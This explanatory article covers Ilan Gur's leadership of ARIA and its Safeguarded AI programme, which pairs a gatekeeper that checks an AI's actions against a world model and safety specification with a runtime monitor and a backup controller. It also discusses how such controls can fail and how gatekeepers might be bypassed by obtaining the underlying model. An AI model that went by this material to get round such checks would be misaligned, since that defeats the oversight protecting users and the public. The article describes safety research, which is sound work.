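# Ilan Gur, ARIA and the Safeguarded AI programme

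## Ilan Gur's career and the funding model he gave ARIA

Ilan Gur, a materials scientist and entrepreneur, became the founding chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 and led it until February 2026. ARIA is a UK public body that funds research with a high risk of failure that could bring large benefits if it works. It runs no laboratories and instead funds universities, companies, charities and individuals, in fields ranging from plant biology to brain implants.

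Under Gur, ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme in which David "davidad" Dalrymple set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. AI safety is a young field, so its funders decide which approaches get a serious trial, who leads them and when the money stops. ARIA made those decisions using a method that Gur built, much of it in reaction to what he had seen in the United States.

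### Career

Gur holds three degrees in materials science and engineering, including a doctorate, from the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Ilan Gur*. He praised how close Berkeley's disciplines were to each other, telling the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 September 2025 that you could walk from the leading experts on Chaucer to the leading experts on machine learning, and that "incredible things happen at those intersections" (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025).

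He went on to found two companies, including Seeo, an advanced battery company that Bosch later bought. Gur came away disillusioned with venture capital. He told Eric Gilliam, a historian of research organisations, in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions* that it was too narrow a way to fund early-stage science, especially in industrial markets. In his surfing analogy, investors look for a wave that is already forming and back a company to ride it, so they can act on an idea only once it has momentum. He wanted ARIA to supply the energy that starts the wave.

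His next job was at ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, where he was a founding programme director. He had plenty of money and good ideas to choose from there, and concluded that neither was the bottleneck. "What mattered were people, institutions, and incentives," he told Gilliam. Without those, funding research was like "pushing on a rope". The most productive groups he funded were startups, or university labs that already behaved as if they were about to become one. So he still believed startups were a good place to do research, but he no longer believed venture capital was the way to finance them.

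In 2014 Gur founded Cyclotron Road, a division of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that gave fellowships to scientists whose technology was too undeveloped for investors. The model grew into a non-profit, Activate. When Gur left for Britain, Activate's board chair, Liesl Schindler, reported more than 140 fellows and more than 100 new companies, which had raised nearly $1 billion in total, in *Activate CEO Ilan Gur to Become CEO of Top UK Innovation Agency*. These are Activate's own figures and have no comparison group, and some of the scientists would presumably have founded companies anyway.

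Gur was the government's second choice to run ARIA. Frontier Economics' *R&D Moonshot?*, written just after the law creating ARIA passed, noted that ministers had appointed Peter Highnam, a former deputy director of the US defence research agency DARPA, but Highnam did not take up the post. In November 2024, Gur told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, 2024) that he would have refused the job five or ten years earlier, when he had not seen the same appetite among scientists for a different kind of support on his visits to Britain.

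ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) made Gur's departure public on 27 June 2025 and opened the search for a successor. Gur told MPs that it was a good moment for someone new because the first staff, programmes and operating rules were in place and funding for the coming years was settled. He is now one of the agency's external advisers, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). He had told MPs that the advisers had no part in governance and did not see confidential information. Imperial College London also lists him among the people of Imperial Global USA.

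### The Act and the money

ARIA's basic design predates Gur. The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) based it on DARPA, which the United States founded in 1958 as ARPA. In the ARPA model, an agency hires technical experts for fixed terms of a few years. Each expert designs a programme around their own vision, picks the projects, visits the teams often and moves money between them as results come in. The policy statement gives the example of an imaginary engineer who wants to build a flying personal transport device. She gets £50,000 to develop a proposal over three months and then £20 million over five years, and needs only two approvals for each spending decision.

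The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to carry out, commission or support research in any science or technology, including social science, inside or outside the UK. ARIA can use grants, loans, investments or prizes. It must "have regard to" the desirability of benefiting the UK through growth, invention or quality of life.

The most cited clause is section 3, under which ARIA "may give particular weight" to large potential benefits from research that "carries a high risk of failure". This permits ARIA to fund such research but does not require it to, although Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told peers that Parliament had mandated an unusual appetite for risk. The permission still matters in practice, because Clifford can cite it when auditors ask about value for money.

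Ministers choose ARIA's chair and chose its first chief executive. They can also attach conditions to its grant and issue directions on national security grounds. The Act gives them no general power to pick programmes, and ARIA does not seek the Treasury's permission for each one it launches. Ministers cannot use the Act's power to dissolve the agency until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. A chief executive may serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

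The government confirmed ARIA's initial budget of £800 million in March 2020. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, promised "at least £1 billion" more, with support running to 2030. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Amy Lewin, 2025) put the sum at £1.22 billion between 2027 and 2030. Chi Onwurah, the Commons committee's chair, compared ARIA's roughly £1 billion over five years with DARPA's $4 billion a year.

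Spending lagged well behind these totals. ARIA spent £30.7 million in the year to March 2025, of which only £16.5 million went on research, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). Gur told MPs this was "exactly as expected", since the programmes pay out over three to five years. In the annual report, however, ARIA conceded that it had started later than planned, that this had delayed spending, and that the funding plan had departed from the original business case. Both accounts can be true if ARIA started late and its spending then grew at a normal rate. Total spending did rise fivefold the following year, to £152.3 million.

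### How a programme comes about

Gur hired people first and let them choose their subjects. ARIA put out an open call for Programme Directors, the scientists and engineers who design and steer its programmes, and hired the first eight together. Clifford feared that eight directors might produce only four programmes. Gur looked for technical depth, independent thinking and a willingness to drop one's own ideas, and he told the second group that each of them had to develop at least one idea besides the one they arrived with. Several directors ended up working outside their original fields: Jacques Carolan, a quantum physicist, took on brain technology, and two medical physicists took on climate tipping points.

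Directors serve three to five years. Gur argued that the limit stops people from shaping funding decisions to suit a career inside ARIA, and that assumptions about a fast-moving field become outdated. He accepted that departing directors can take knowledge with them.

A new director's first task is to define an opportunity space, ARIA's name for a broad area that is important, underexplored for its importance, and ripe for a breakthrough. The space comes before the programme because Gur does not think anyone can tell in advance which speculative project will succeed, so he wants to be sure at least that the projects are aimed at something useful. Angie Burnett, a plant physiologist, arrived thinking about food security and defined a space called "Programmable Plants". She reasoned that crops already operate at the scale of the climate problem, in gigatonnes of carbon, yet a new variety can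 take 18 years to develop. Synthetic biologists told her that plants were hard and that mammals were more interesting.

Within the space, the director drafts a programme thesis, which sets out a goal and the reasoning behind it, and ARIA publishes it for comment. Burnett also held a workshop for about 65 synthetic biologists and plant scientists. Gur asked for a show of hands, and most attendees indicated that they had known fewer than five of the others beforehand. He says some of the doubters later joined collaborations on plants.

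The thesis then goes to an internal review. Gur gave peers the four tests that it has to pass:

1. Is the programme worth attempting, in that success would have a reasonable chance of transforming something?
2. Does it differ from what others already fund?
3. Is the goal clear enough that researchers know what they are applying for?
4. Has the director designed it responsibly, with regard to regulation, governance and social and ethical questions?

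Baroness Willis, a plant scientist, questioned Gur on the second test. She said the Gates Foundation had already put a lot of money into re-engineering rice, and asked what was new about Burnett's programme. Gur replied that its goal was new. The programme aims to build a synthetic organelle, a working compartment inside the plant cell, that the plant maintains and researchers can transfer. He said related work existed, but most of the field thought this goal was "really out there".

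After approval, ARIA invites bids. Outside reviewers comment on them, but the director chooses and can overrule the reviewers. Under Gur, every major award also needed the chief executive's signature. Gur described panels that asked how ARIA could turn down the best-known name in a field, and a director who preferred a postdoc's idea because it fitted the thesis better. ARIA's board stays out of individual programmes. The agency does not ask the people and teams it funds, whom it calls Creators, to find matching money. Some ARPA-style agencies want a partner to cover perhaps a fifth of the cost as proof of interest. Gur thought such proof could just as easily count against a project, since ARIA looks for projects nobody else will fund.

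Alongside its programmes, ARIA makes seed awards to fund ideas that a director's thesis misses. An applicant writes three pages on why the idea obsesses them and why no one else will fund it, and ARIA answers within three weeks. Gur says the awards are up to £500,000, but ARIA reported 27 seed agreements worth £15 million, an average of about £555,000, so some must have been larger. A good result can lead to a bigger project or a whole programme. In his farewell note, *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur recalls that the agency announced the first round before it had any system for signing contracts or moving money. In a later round, ARIA asked applicants where they would like to do the work, and about 23 per cent chose "Still Undecided". Gur read this as a sign that many researchers would leave their current institution if a grant let them.

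Once projects are funded, directors check each one every quarter to see whether it is still likely to contribute to the programme and whether the team is working with enough intensity. They mark projects red, amber or green, and Gur told MPs he was pleased to see reds because a red meant someone had learned something. His main example was Suraj Bramhavar, whose Scaling Compute programme seeks a thousandfold cut in the cost of AI hardware. Within six months Bramhavar judged that two of his projects were not what he had thought they were, and ARIA "moved to shut down" both.

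Gur cared at least as much about expanding the best work as about stopping work. He wanted ARIA to find the 5 per cent of its work that looked most valuable, multiply it by ten and shrink the rest. He told Gilliam that something would have gone wrong if no single area ended up with a big share of the budget, and that he could imagine a share as high as 80 per cent. He never got to try this on that scale. Clifford told MPs in September 2025 that ARIA had not yet reached such decisions. The first large one came in February 2026, the month of the handover, when the agency announced £50 million for a hardware testbed that builds on Bramhavar's programme.

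### Betting where experts disagree

Gur gave his directors a rule of thumb for judging a programme, which was to imagine polling experts about it. If they all think it brilliant, ARIA has made a mistake, because someone is probably doing it already. If they all think it hopeless, it probably is. If half call it brilliant and half a total waste, "we may be on to something". The idea came from hearing someone at DARPA say that the agency exists to increase variance in the research system. A committee that needs consensus will drop an idea that only a minority believes in, so such ideas accumulate without funding.

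I find it easiest to see what is right in this with a little arithmetic, using invented numbers.

A public funder adds something only when the work succeeds and nobody else would have paid for it. Suppose a universally praised programme has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance that no one else would fund it. Multiplying these gives ARIA an expected contribution of 5 per cent of the value of success. For a universally rejected programme, with chances of 1 and 95 per cent, the figure is about 1 per cent. For one that splits the experts, with chances of 15 and 70 per cent, it is 10.5 per cent, the highest of the three.

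But if the divisive programme's chance of success is 5 per cent instead of 15, its score falls to 3.5 per cent, behind the safe choice. Which programme ranks higher depends on how often divisive ideas work, and the split among experts doesn't show that. Experts disagree over good ideas with thin evidence, but also over vague proposals, old feuds between schools, and bad ideas with a few eloquent supporters. The result also depends on whom you ask. Burnett would have got different answers from plant scientists and synthetic biologists.

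Gur makes a limited claim for the rule. In his farewell note he calls some expert scepticism a "necessary signal", which means it may not be sufficient. Talking to Gilliam, he himself asked how you know when a horrible idea really is horrible, but his answer mostly explained why consensus panels lose good minority ideas and gave no way to identify the good ones. The poll also seems to be a thought experiment, since Gur told peers that he "should be able to" run one and reported no results.

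ARIA relies instead on the size of its portfolio. Clifford's standard is that each programme, if it were the only one to succeed, should justify ARIA's existence. Lord Wei asked how the agency weighs a project with a 5 per cent chance of success, and Gur replied that the error bars on any such estimate are very wide. If each programme did have a 5 per cent chance, independent of the others, the seven programmes ARIA had at the time would give a 30 per cent chance of at least one success, and the 15 it had by March 2026 would give 54 per cent. At 1 per cent each, though, 15 programmes would give only 14 per cent. A portfolio can therefore make up for low odds only if they are not too low, and nobody at ARIA can yet say what the odds are.

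### The sceptics' case

Ministers justified ARIA largely by DARPA's record. The UK government's policy statement cited the network that became the internet, a forerunner of GPS, the first weather satellite and the speech recognition behind Siri. This list leaves out how many programmes failed and what they cost, and it does not show how much of the success came from the model and how much from decades of American defence money. The statement also names several later agencies modelled on DARPA, including ARPA-E, but all the successes it lists are DARPA's. Gur makes the case more carefully. He calls DARPA an "existence proof" that a funder can work differently and change the world, and says it is not obvious how the model translates to Britain.

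ARIA also differs from DARPA in who might buy its inventions. Baroness Neville-Jones pointed out that DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which has the money to buy what the agency invents, and that the British government is poor at buying British inventions. Gur answered from his time at ARPA-E, which also worked in markets where the state was not the buyer. He said it had relied on entrepreneurs to carry results forward. ARIA therefore pays outside organisations, its Activation Partners, to help scientists start companies. By mid-2026 one of these partners had supported 86 scientists and engineers, who had founded 26 companies and raised a little over £7.5 million. This is a respectable start, but far less than a customer like the Department of Defense can offer.

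Lord Drayson doubted that the companies would stay in Britain. British scientific breakthroughs have long made money in other countries, and he asked why ARIA's would be different. Clifford replied that a country gains much more from adopting new technology than from owning it. Gur spoke of talent and timing, then conceded that this "may not be satisfactory as a quantitative or data-based answer". Drayson said he was not convinced. Gur had a better reply to Baroness Neuberger, who was worried about the size of the budget. He said that ARIA does not try to take an idea from nothing to market by itself, and relies on the research base that other funders have already built.

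The Labour MP Allison Gardner, who has worked as a scientist, criticised the timescale. She said ARIA talks about changes that take decades but funds them for three to five years at a time, when a team may barely get its apparatus working in that period. Gur agreed that this was a tension. He described each programme as a first step that a second or third could follow, while Clifford argued that a project still dependent on ARIA after five years has failed to interest anyone else. Gardner said it sounded like the short-term funding that researchers already suffer from.

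Her colleague Emily Darlington was thinking of the Technology Strategy Board, now Innovate UK, which she had helped set up. Its founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in an appetite for risk, but it faded. Clifford thought ARIA's independent board and its clause on failure would prevent the same thing happening there. Gur pointed to ARIA's small size, saying that with 16 directors and a chief executive around one table, somebody could explain every award. These safeguards have not been tested for long. In his farewell note, Gur names the drift towards "normalcy and conservatism" as the biggest risk ARIA faces.

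At the time of that hearing, in September 2025, ARIA had committed roughly £450 million and its first programmes were still running, so there were almost no results by which to judge the method under debate. Producing those results became the job of Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher. ARIA chose her from about 330 applicants and announced her appointment in November, and she took over in February 2026. Fisher had run DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes. Earlier at DARPA, she had led a project to build provably secure software for military vehicles, a goal similar to those of Safeguarded AI.

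## Safeguarded AI as ARIA first funded it

David Dalrymple was in ARIA's first group of Programme Directors, who were in place by August 2023. He is a software engineer who worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He came to ARIA from Oxford, where he was a research fellow in technical AI safety, according to The Gradient Podcast's *Davidad Dalrymple*. Unlike some of his colleagues, he had already chosen his subject when he arrived. By late 2024 he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system behaves reliably, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

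He held a first workshop in December 2023 and published a programme thesis in February 2024. ARIA opened the programme for funding on 11 April 2024 with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: TA1.1 Theory* (2024). ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), is dated 12 November 2024, but ARIA almost certainly wrote it earlier. In it, ARIA describes the April call as live and promises others in the coming months, yet a second call had already opened and closed by November.

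### The trouble with testing

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the revised version of Dalrymple's thesis, began with two common ways of checking an AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers give the model a fixed list of prompts and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Both can reveal a danger, but Dalrymple argued that finding none gives little confidence that the model is safe, because users will try prompts that no tester thought of and will build the model into larger systems that nobody tested.

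Passing many tests does not rule out frequent failures. Suppose a system passes all of 10,000 random tests. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A controller that makes one decision a minute could then fail every two or three days. This estimate assumes that real use resembles the tests.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every plausible starting condition, including untested ones. He acknowledged that most researchers thought this impossible or impractical, and said this was why it had received so little funding. Gur had told his directors to look for ideas that divided experts in this way.

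Dalrymple was also concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. He cited the 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company heads ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he used a simple game-theoretic model to explain why the people building AI do not slow down. If they believe that safe systems need 30 more years of research and will capture only 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI, none of them has a reason to wait. If they believe the figures are 13 years and 6 per cent, waiting becomes rational for each of them as long as the others wait too. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would shift beliefs in this way. The numbers are his assumptions, and a small change in them can alter the result. At around 14 years, the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by racing.

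### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple proposed to build a gatekeeper, a system that checks another AI's actions against a mathematical description of the world and a statement of what is safe.

People and AI systems would first build the description, or world model, which would cover only the parts of the world that matter to the task. AI assistants would extract data from spreadsheets, drawings and scientific papers and propose equations, while human experts supervised and audited the result. The modellers would assign an event a probability if its odds were known, and otherwise give a range without choosing a value within it. This would produce a class of possible models instead of a single best guess.

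The people affected would then agree on a safety specification, written in the terms of the model. It might limit the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. If *C* is the AI controller and *ε* is the highest risk people will accept, the requirement is:

*P*ₘ(harm | *C*) ≤ *ε*, for every model *m* in the class.

The limit therefore has to hold even in the worst of the models.

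Next, developers would turn a powerful general AI model into a narrower one for the task. During training, they could block any action the verifier would reject and use the cases where the specification failed as new examples.

Another AI would then search for a proof that the trained system meets the specification. Nobody has to trust this AI, because it must produce a certificate that a small, simple program can check. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Dalrymple was not sure that such proofs were feasible, so his revised thesis also allows weaker evidence, such as estimates guaranteed to become accurate only in the limit, as long as the method includes a search for the worst case.

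In the last step, after deployment, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller takes over if the safety check fails. The backup performs the task less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

### An example with made-up numbers

ARIA often used the electricity grid as an example, and put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3. The figures below are invented to show the method.

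A controller schedules power for a city, half an hour at a time. In the world model, demand can be anything from 950 to 1,050 megawatts (MW), and a wind farm delivers anything from 100 to 200 MW. One 150 MW gas generator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any half-hour, and the other gas plants never fail. The safety specification allows a shortage in at most 1 half-hour in 100,000, or about once every six years.

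The controller first proposes running 950 MW of gas, including the unreliable generator. With the wind at its weakest, the city has 1,050 MW, just enough for the highest demand. But if the generator fails, the city could run short, so the lowest limit anyone can prove on the chance of a shortage is 1 in 1,000. That could mean 17 or 18 shortages a year, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

The controller then adds a 150 MW battery on standby, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A shortage now requires both failures, so if they are independent, its chance is at most 1 in 1,000,000. The gatekeeper accepts this plan. The proof covers every combination of demand and wind within the two ranges, whereas a test covers only the combinations someone tried.

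If the wind farm's output drops to 80 MW, the proof no longer applies, because the model did not allow for so little wind. The monitor detects this and switches control to the backup controller, which starts every spare plant. This costs more but keeps the power on.

### Three technical areas

Dalrymple split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address an objection that sceptics might raise. The objection for TA1 (tools) was that nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world. For TA2 (machine learning), it was that even if safety could be specified, a provably safe system could not compete with ordinary AI. For TA3 (applications), it was that nobody would use such a system even if it worked.

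| Part | Task | ARIA's planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | A mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs | £3.5m, then about £1.9m |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Software and user interfaces | £14.2m |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Ways for groups to agree on acceptable risks | £3.4m |
| TA2 Machine learning | AI that builds models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £18m |
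| TA3 Applications | Trials in real industries | £5.4m, then about £8.4m |

These sums add up to about £55 million of the programme's £59 million. The £14.2 million figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the others come from ARIA's calls and programme page.

ARIA began with theory because most of the thesis depended on it. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, from universities, small companies and independent researchers. Many work in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. This is useful because a model of a power grid may have to connect to a model of an epidemic, for instance when a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. ARIA wanted the teams to converge on a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation, and required them to make their work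 open source.

TA2 (machine learning), by contrast, was to run in secret inside one organisation. Dalrymple reasoned that a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for people with bad specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA2 Phase 2* (2025), which opened in June, therefore ruled out companies and universities as hosts and asked for a British non-profit with strong security and an independent-minded board. It also required applicants to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, though ARIA did not usually ask for matching money. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme.

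Dalrymple had planned to open the call for applications last, but moved it to second after people who commented on the thesis worried about whether the tools would be useful in practice. In *Safeguarded AI: TA3 Applications*, published in August 2024, ARIA looked for industries where full use of the technology could be worth billions of pounds. Its stretch goal was for an operator to be using a safeguarded system in daily work by 2028.

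On the same day, 7 August 2024, ARIA announced that Yoshua Bengio had become the programme's Scientific Director. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He was to advise on science and strategy, especially in TA2 (machine learning) and TA3 (applications), according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). Dalrymple continued to run the programme. Bengio had already been working on a similar idea he called the Cautious Scientist, and his arrival gave a contested approach a famous supporter.

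### The first applications

ARIA chose nine teams for TA3 (applications). Their first job was to learn what users needed, write models by hand and prepare test problems, so it was too early to expect a proven controller from them.

HASH, a software startup that studied the supply chains of drug companies, leads the team that has produced the most results. During 2025 it held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, and worked with Oxford researchers to turn supply-chain processes into mathematical models. ARIA published the findings as *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. Many of the people HASH interviewed could not see how an AI system had reached its recommendation, so they repeated the analysis by hand, and the AI added to their work instead of reducing it. This suggests demand for AI that gives reasons people can check.

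But HASH also found that few of them wanted full automation soon. They wanted to approve and edit an AI's decisions, and HASH concluded that the first products would probably support human planners instead of acting alone, unlike the autonomous controllers in the thesis. HASH sells AI software to this kind of customer, which is a reason for some caution about its more optimistic estimates.

Another team, led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, chose the electricity grid. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for one central controller. Morstyn's project, SAGEflex, studies how AI agents could each manage some of these devices while learning to work together. Grid operators have so far avoided this technique because it has no safety guarantees. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*,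 the team promised safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and a software platform.

The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca are working on using AI to control drug manufacturing. Their project began in January 2025 and runs until November 2027, according to the university's *Safeguarded AI TA3*. This is the project Gur chose to tell MPs about.

### What Gur said for the programme

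In the launch announcement, Gur said that AI might be the defining technology of the century, but that people would benefit only from "systems whose outputs can be verified and relied upon". He added that if the programme could demonstrate its idea, it would change how people think about AI safety.

He gave a fuller account to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025, after Allison Gardner asked whether Britain could lead the world in AI assurance, or checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Gur said some of the greatest value would come from AI in physical systems such as factories, power grids and robots, where the risks differ from those of software alone. Dalrymple had noticed that the mathematicians who study verification and the researchers who build AI rarely worked together. If they did, mathematics might provide "at least probabilistic, if not deterministic,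 guarantees" of how an AI would behave.

Most of his answer was about adoption. Gur said nobody would use the method if it "squashes the value that could come out of AI", so Dalrymple had looked early on for companies that could do something new with it, and Gur gave AstraZeneca as an example. Drug makers cannot automate some of their processes today because they do not understand well enough what an AI's adjustments would do to the drug. A guarantee would let them automate those processes, so they would have a commercial reason to want it. This is a good argument for industries that already hold back for safety reasons, but it is much weaker for the companies that worried Dalrymple, which are happy to release AI without guarantees.

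Later in the session, Gur said that ARIA cannot engineer outcomes and looks instead for early signs: new capabilities, new research communities, and talent and money moving into a field. By September 2025, Safeguarded AI had brought together 22 theory projects and nine application teams, which could count as a new community. However, a funder can create a community by paying for one, so a new capability would have been much stronger evidence.

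Gur also said at the hearing that ARIA, as a new agency, could build AI into the way it works, and during a discussion of copyright he wondered whether someone could invent a way to track what AI models train on. His known remarks on AI are about verification, trust and AI as a research tool, and don't show what he thinks about catastrophic risk. He approved a programme whose thesis opens with that risk, but he presented it to the public and to MPs mainly as a way to make AI useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

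### Can a proof cover the real world?

The main technical objection to Safeguarded AI is that a proof is only as good as the world model and specification behind it. In the grid example, the battery plan's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 assumed that the generator and the battery fail independently. If a cold snap can disable both at once, the true chance of a shortage could be as high as 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the agreed limit, even though every step of the proof is correct.

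*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) based the objection on engineering practice. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain failures in the code but did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of a Mars mission, so even perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent.

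Dickson then considered what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

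Some of this criticism is aimed at a stricter standard than ARIA's. Dickson wrote that most advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of zero, while ARIA asked only for a limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Bengio and others, likewise ranks verification methods by how much they can guarantee, with proven limits on risk near the top. One reader replied that Dickson had hardly engaged with Dalrymple's version, and that nobody needs to simulate a whole body to answer a narrower question about what a DNA machine is making. These corrections are fair, but they do not fully answer the objection, because a limit on probability also depends on the model.

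A better reply is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. ARIA asked its theory teams for models that "soundly over approximate" reality, meaning models that include everything that can happen and probably some things that cannot. A proof that holds across such a model also holds in the real world, even if the model is crude. A cautious engineer would not assume that the battery and the generator fail independently. The provable limit would then go back to 1 in 1,000, and the gatekeeper would reject the plan until someone added more reserves. So pessimism can restore the guarantee, but the extra reserves cost money, and if the model is pessimistic enough, the gatekeeper will reject every plan worth having. The modellers also have to include the right dangers, and in the example they did not expect the wind to fall to 80 MW.

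Dalrymple's monitor and backup controller are meant to handle such surprises. They work if the sensors detect the problem in time and there is a safe state to return to. An electricity grid with spare plants has a safe state, but there is none once a pathogen has escaped.

The objection is therefore more serious for some of the programme's goals than for others. For its first applications, ARIA asked for problems where scientists already understand the system and small measurement errors do not make the predictions unreliable. That excludes most of Dickson's examples. But ARIA also described the far more ambitious goal of building a combined model of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of AI systems would use this model to keep other AI systems in check. The model would have to cover biology and human behaviour, and I think Dickson is right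 about those. A working grid controller would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone could build the larger model.

Steve Omohundro, whose own proposals Dickson had criticised, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI to become so much better at mathematics that it would change what is possible. Better AI makes proofs easier to produce and may help people write models, but it cannot make up for missing measurements.

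Specifications have received less attention than world models, but they may prove just as hard. HASH's published safety criteria for shipping medicines require the system to always detect correctly when a product gets too warm or too cold. No real system can meet this requirement, because sensors fail, so someone has to decide how often a missed warning is acceptable and who has a say in that decision. ARIA set aside the £3.4 million for TA1.4 (sociotechnical integration) partly to study such decisions, and Dalrymple wanted people to be able to revise a specification as they learned more. Revision makes it easier to correct an omission, but usually only after somebody has noticed it.

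World models cause the least trouble when the system being verified is software, because a program's behaviour follows from its code, whereas no code determines a city's demand for electricity. Despite his scepticism, Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software. In its 2024 call for applications, ARIA agreed that software suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, but left it out because experts already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change what people thought possible.

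## How Safeguarded AI was redirected from late 2025

The £18 million award for TA2 (machine learning) was to be the largest grant in Safeguarded AI. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids, then cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple explained how this happened in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He had been talking to Nora Ammann, the programme's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, and mentioned that he would more likely than not choose none of the bidders. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so late. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and they called Gur, who said, "Great, let's do it."

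Dalrymple had doubts about the award, not the bidders. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities he needed "by default", so paying a separate team to develop them seemed much less worthwhile. Gur had wanted his directors to stop work for reasons like this, and cancelling early spared the bidders further effort on proposals that would probably have failed. But they had already worked on their bids for months, and ARIA cancelled before judging the final versions. None of the bidders seems to have commented publicly, so the only detailed account of the decision is ARIA's.

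ARIA made the remaining changes in 2026, mostly after Kathleen Fisher had replaced Gur in February.

| When | What ARIA did | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| By 28 November 2025 | Cancelled the £18m award for TA2 (machine learning) | Gur |
| January to May 2026 | Dropped the second call for TA3 (applications) | Gur or Fisher |
| February to May 2026 | Made Ammann Programme Director in place of Dalrymple | Fisher |
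| May 2026 | Published a new thesis and opened a cybersecurity call | Fisher |
| After 1 July 2026 | Chose eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22m | Fisher |

The notice dropping the second applications call is undated. ARIA probably wrote it between January and May, because it refers to the November announcement as "late last year" and uses the numbering of the technical areas that it replaced in May. Either chief executive could therefore have approved it. The call would have funded more work on physical systems such as power grids. ARIA let the existing application teams continue to their planned end dates and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

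According to ARIA, Dalrymple chose to become a Technical Advisor. Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch. The teams building the programme's tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Gur's only documented part in the redirection was agreeing to cancel the machine-learning award.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, Dalrymple said the main reason was that AI had improved faster than he had planned for. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also showed the last four or five models exceeding expectations.

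ARIA said at the time that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed. But in the thesis it published six months later, ARIA added that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it would now try to make society more resilient to advanced AI instead. Faster AI, the other reason for the change, makes proofs easier to produce and so makes a gatekeeper easier to build, but the lack of agreement makes it less likely that anyone will have to use one.

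ARIA also said that events had disproved one of its original assumptions, that high-risk AI with both harmful and beneficial uses might not become openly available. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to customers. A company would keep its general model to itself and let customers use it only through a gatekeeper, for a particular task with an agreed specification. This reduces the risk only if people planning harm cannot bypass the gatekeeper by getting the general model some other way. ARIA did not name the models that led it to change its mind.

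### A toolkit for AI agents

ARIA said it would move the £18 million to TA1 (tooling), which aims to build an open-source toolkit for producing software and other designs together with proofs that they are correct.

People and AI systems would first write a specification of what a program must do. Many AI agents would then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. As in the original design, a small proof checker would reject the proof if any step did not follow, so nobody would need to trust the agents.

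Existing proof software was designed for people, who work slowly and store their work in text files. ARIA wants a database in which programs, specifications and proofs are structured objects that AI agents can search and combine. Each agent would have its own copy, so many agents could explore different proofs at once. The database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof, and when two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the rule the changes had broken.

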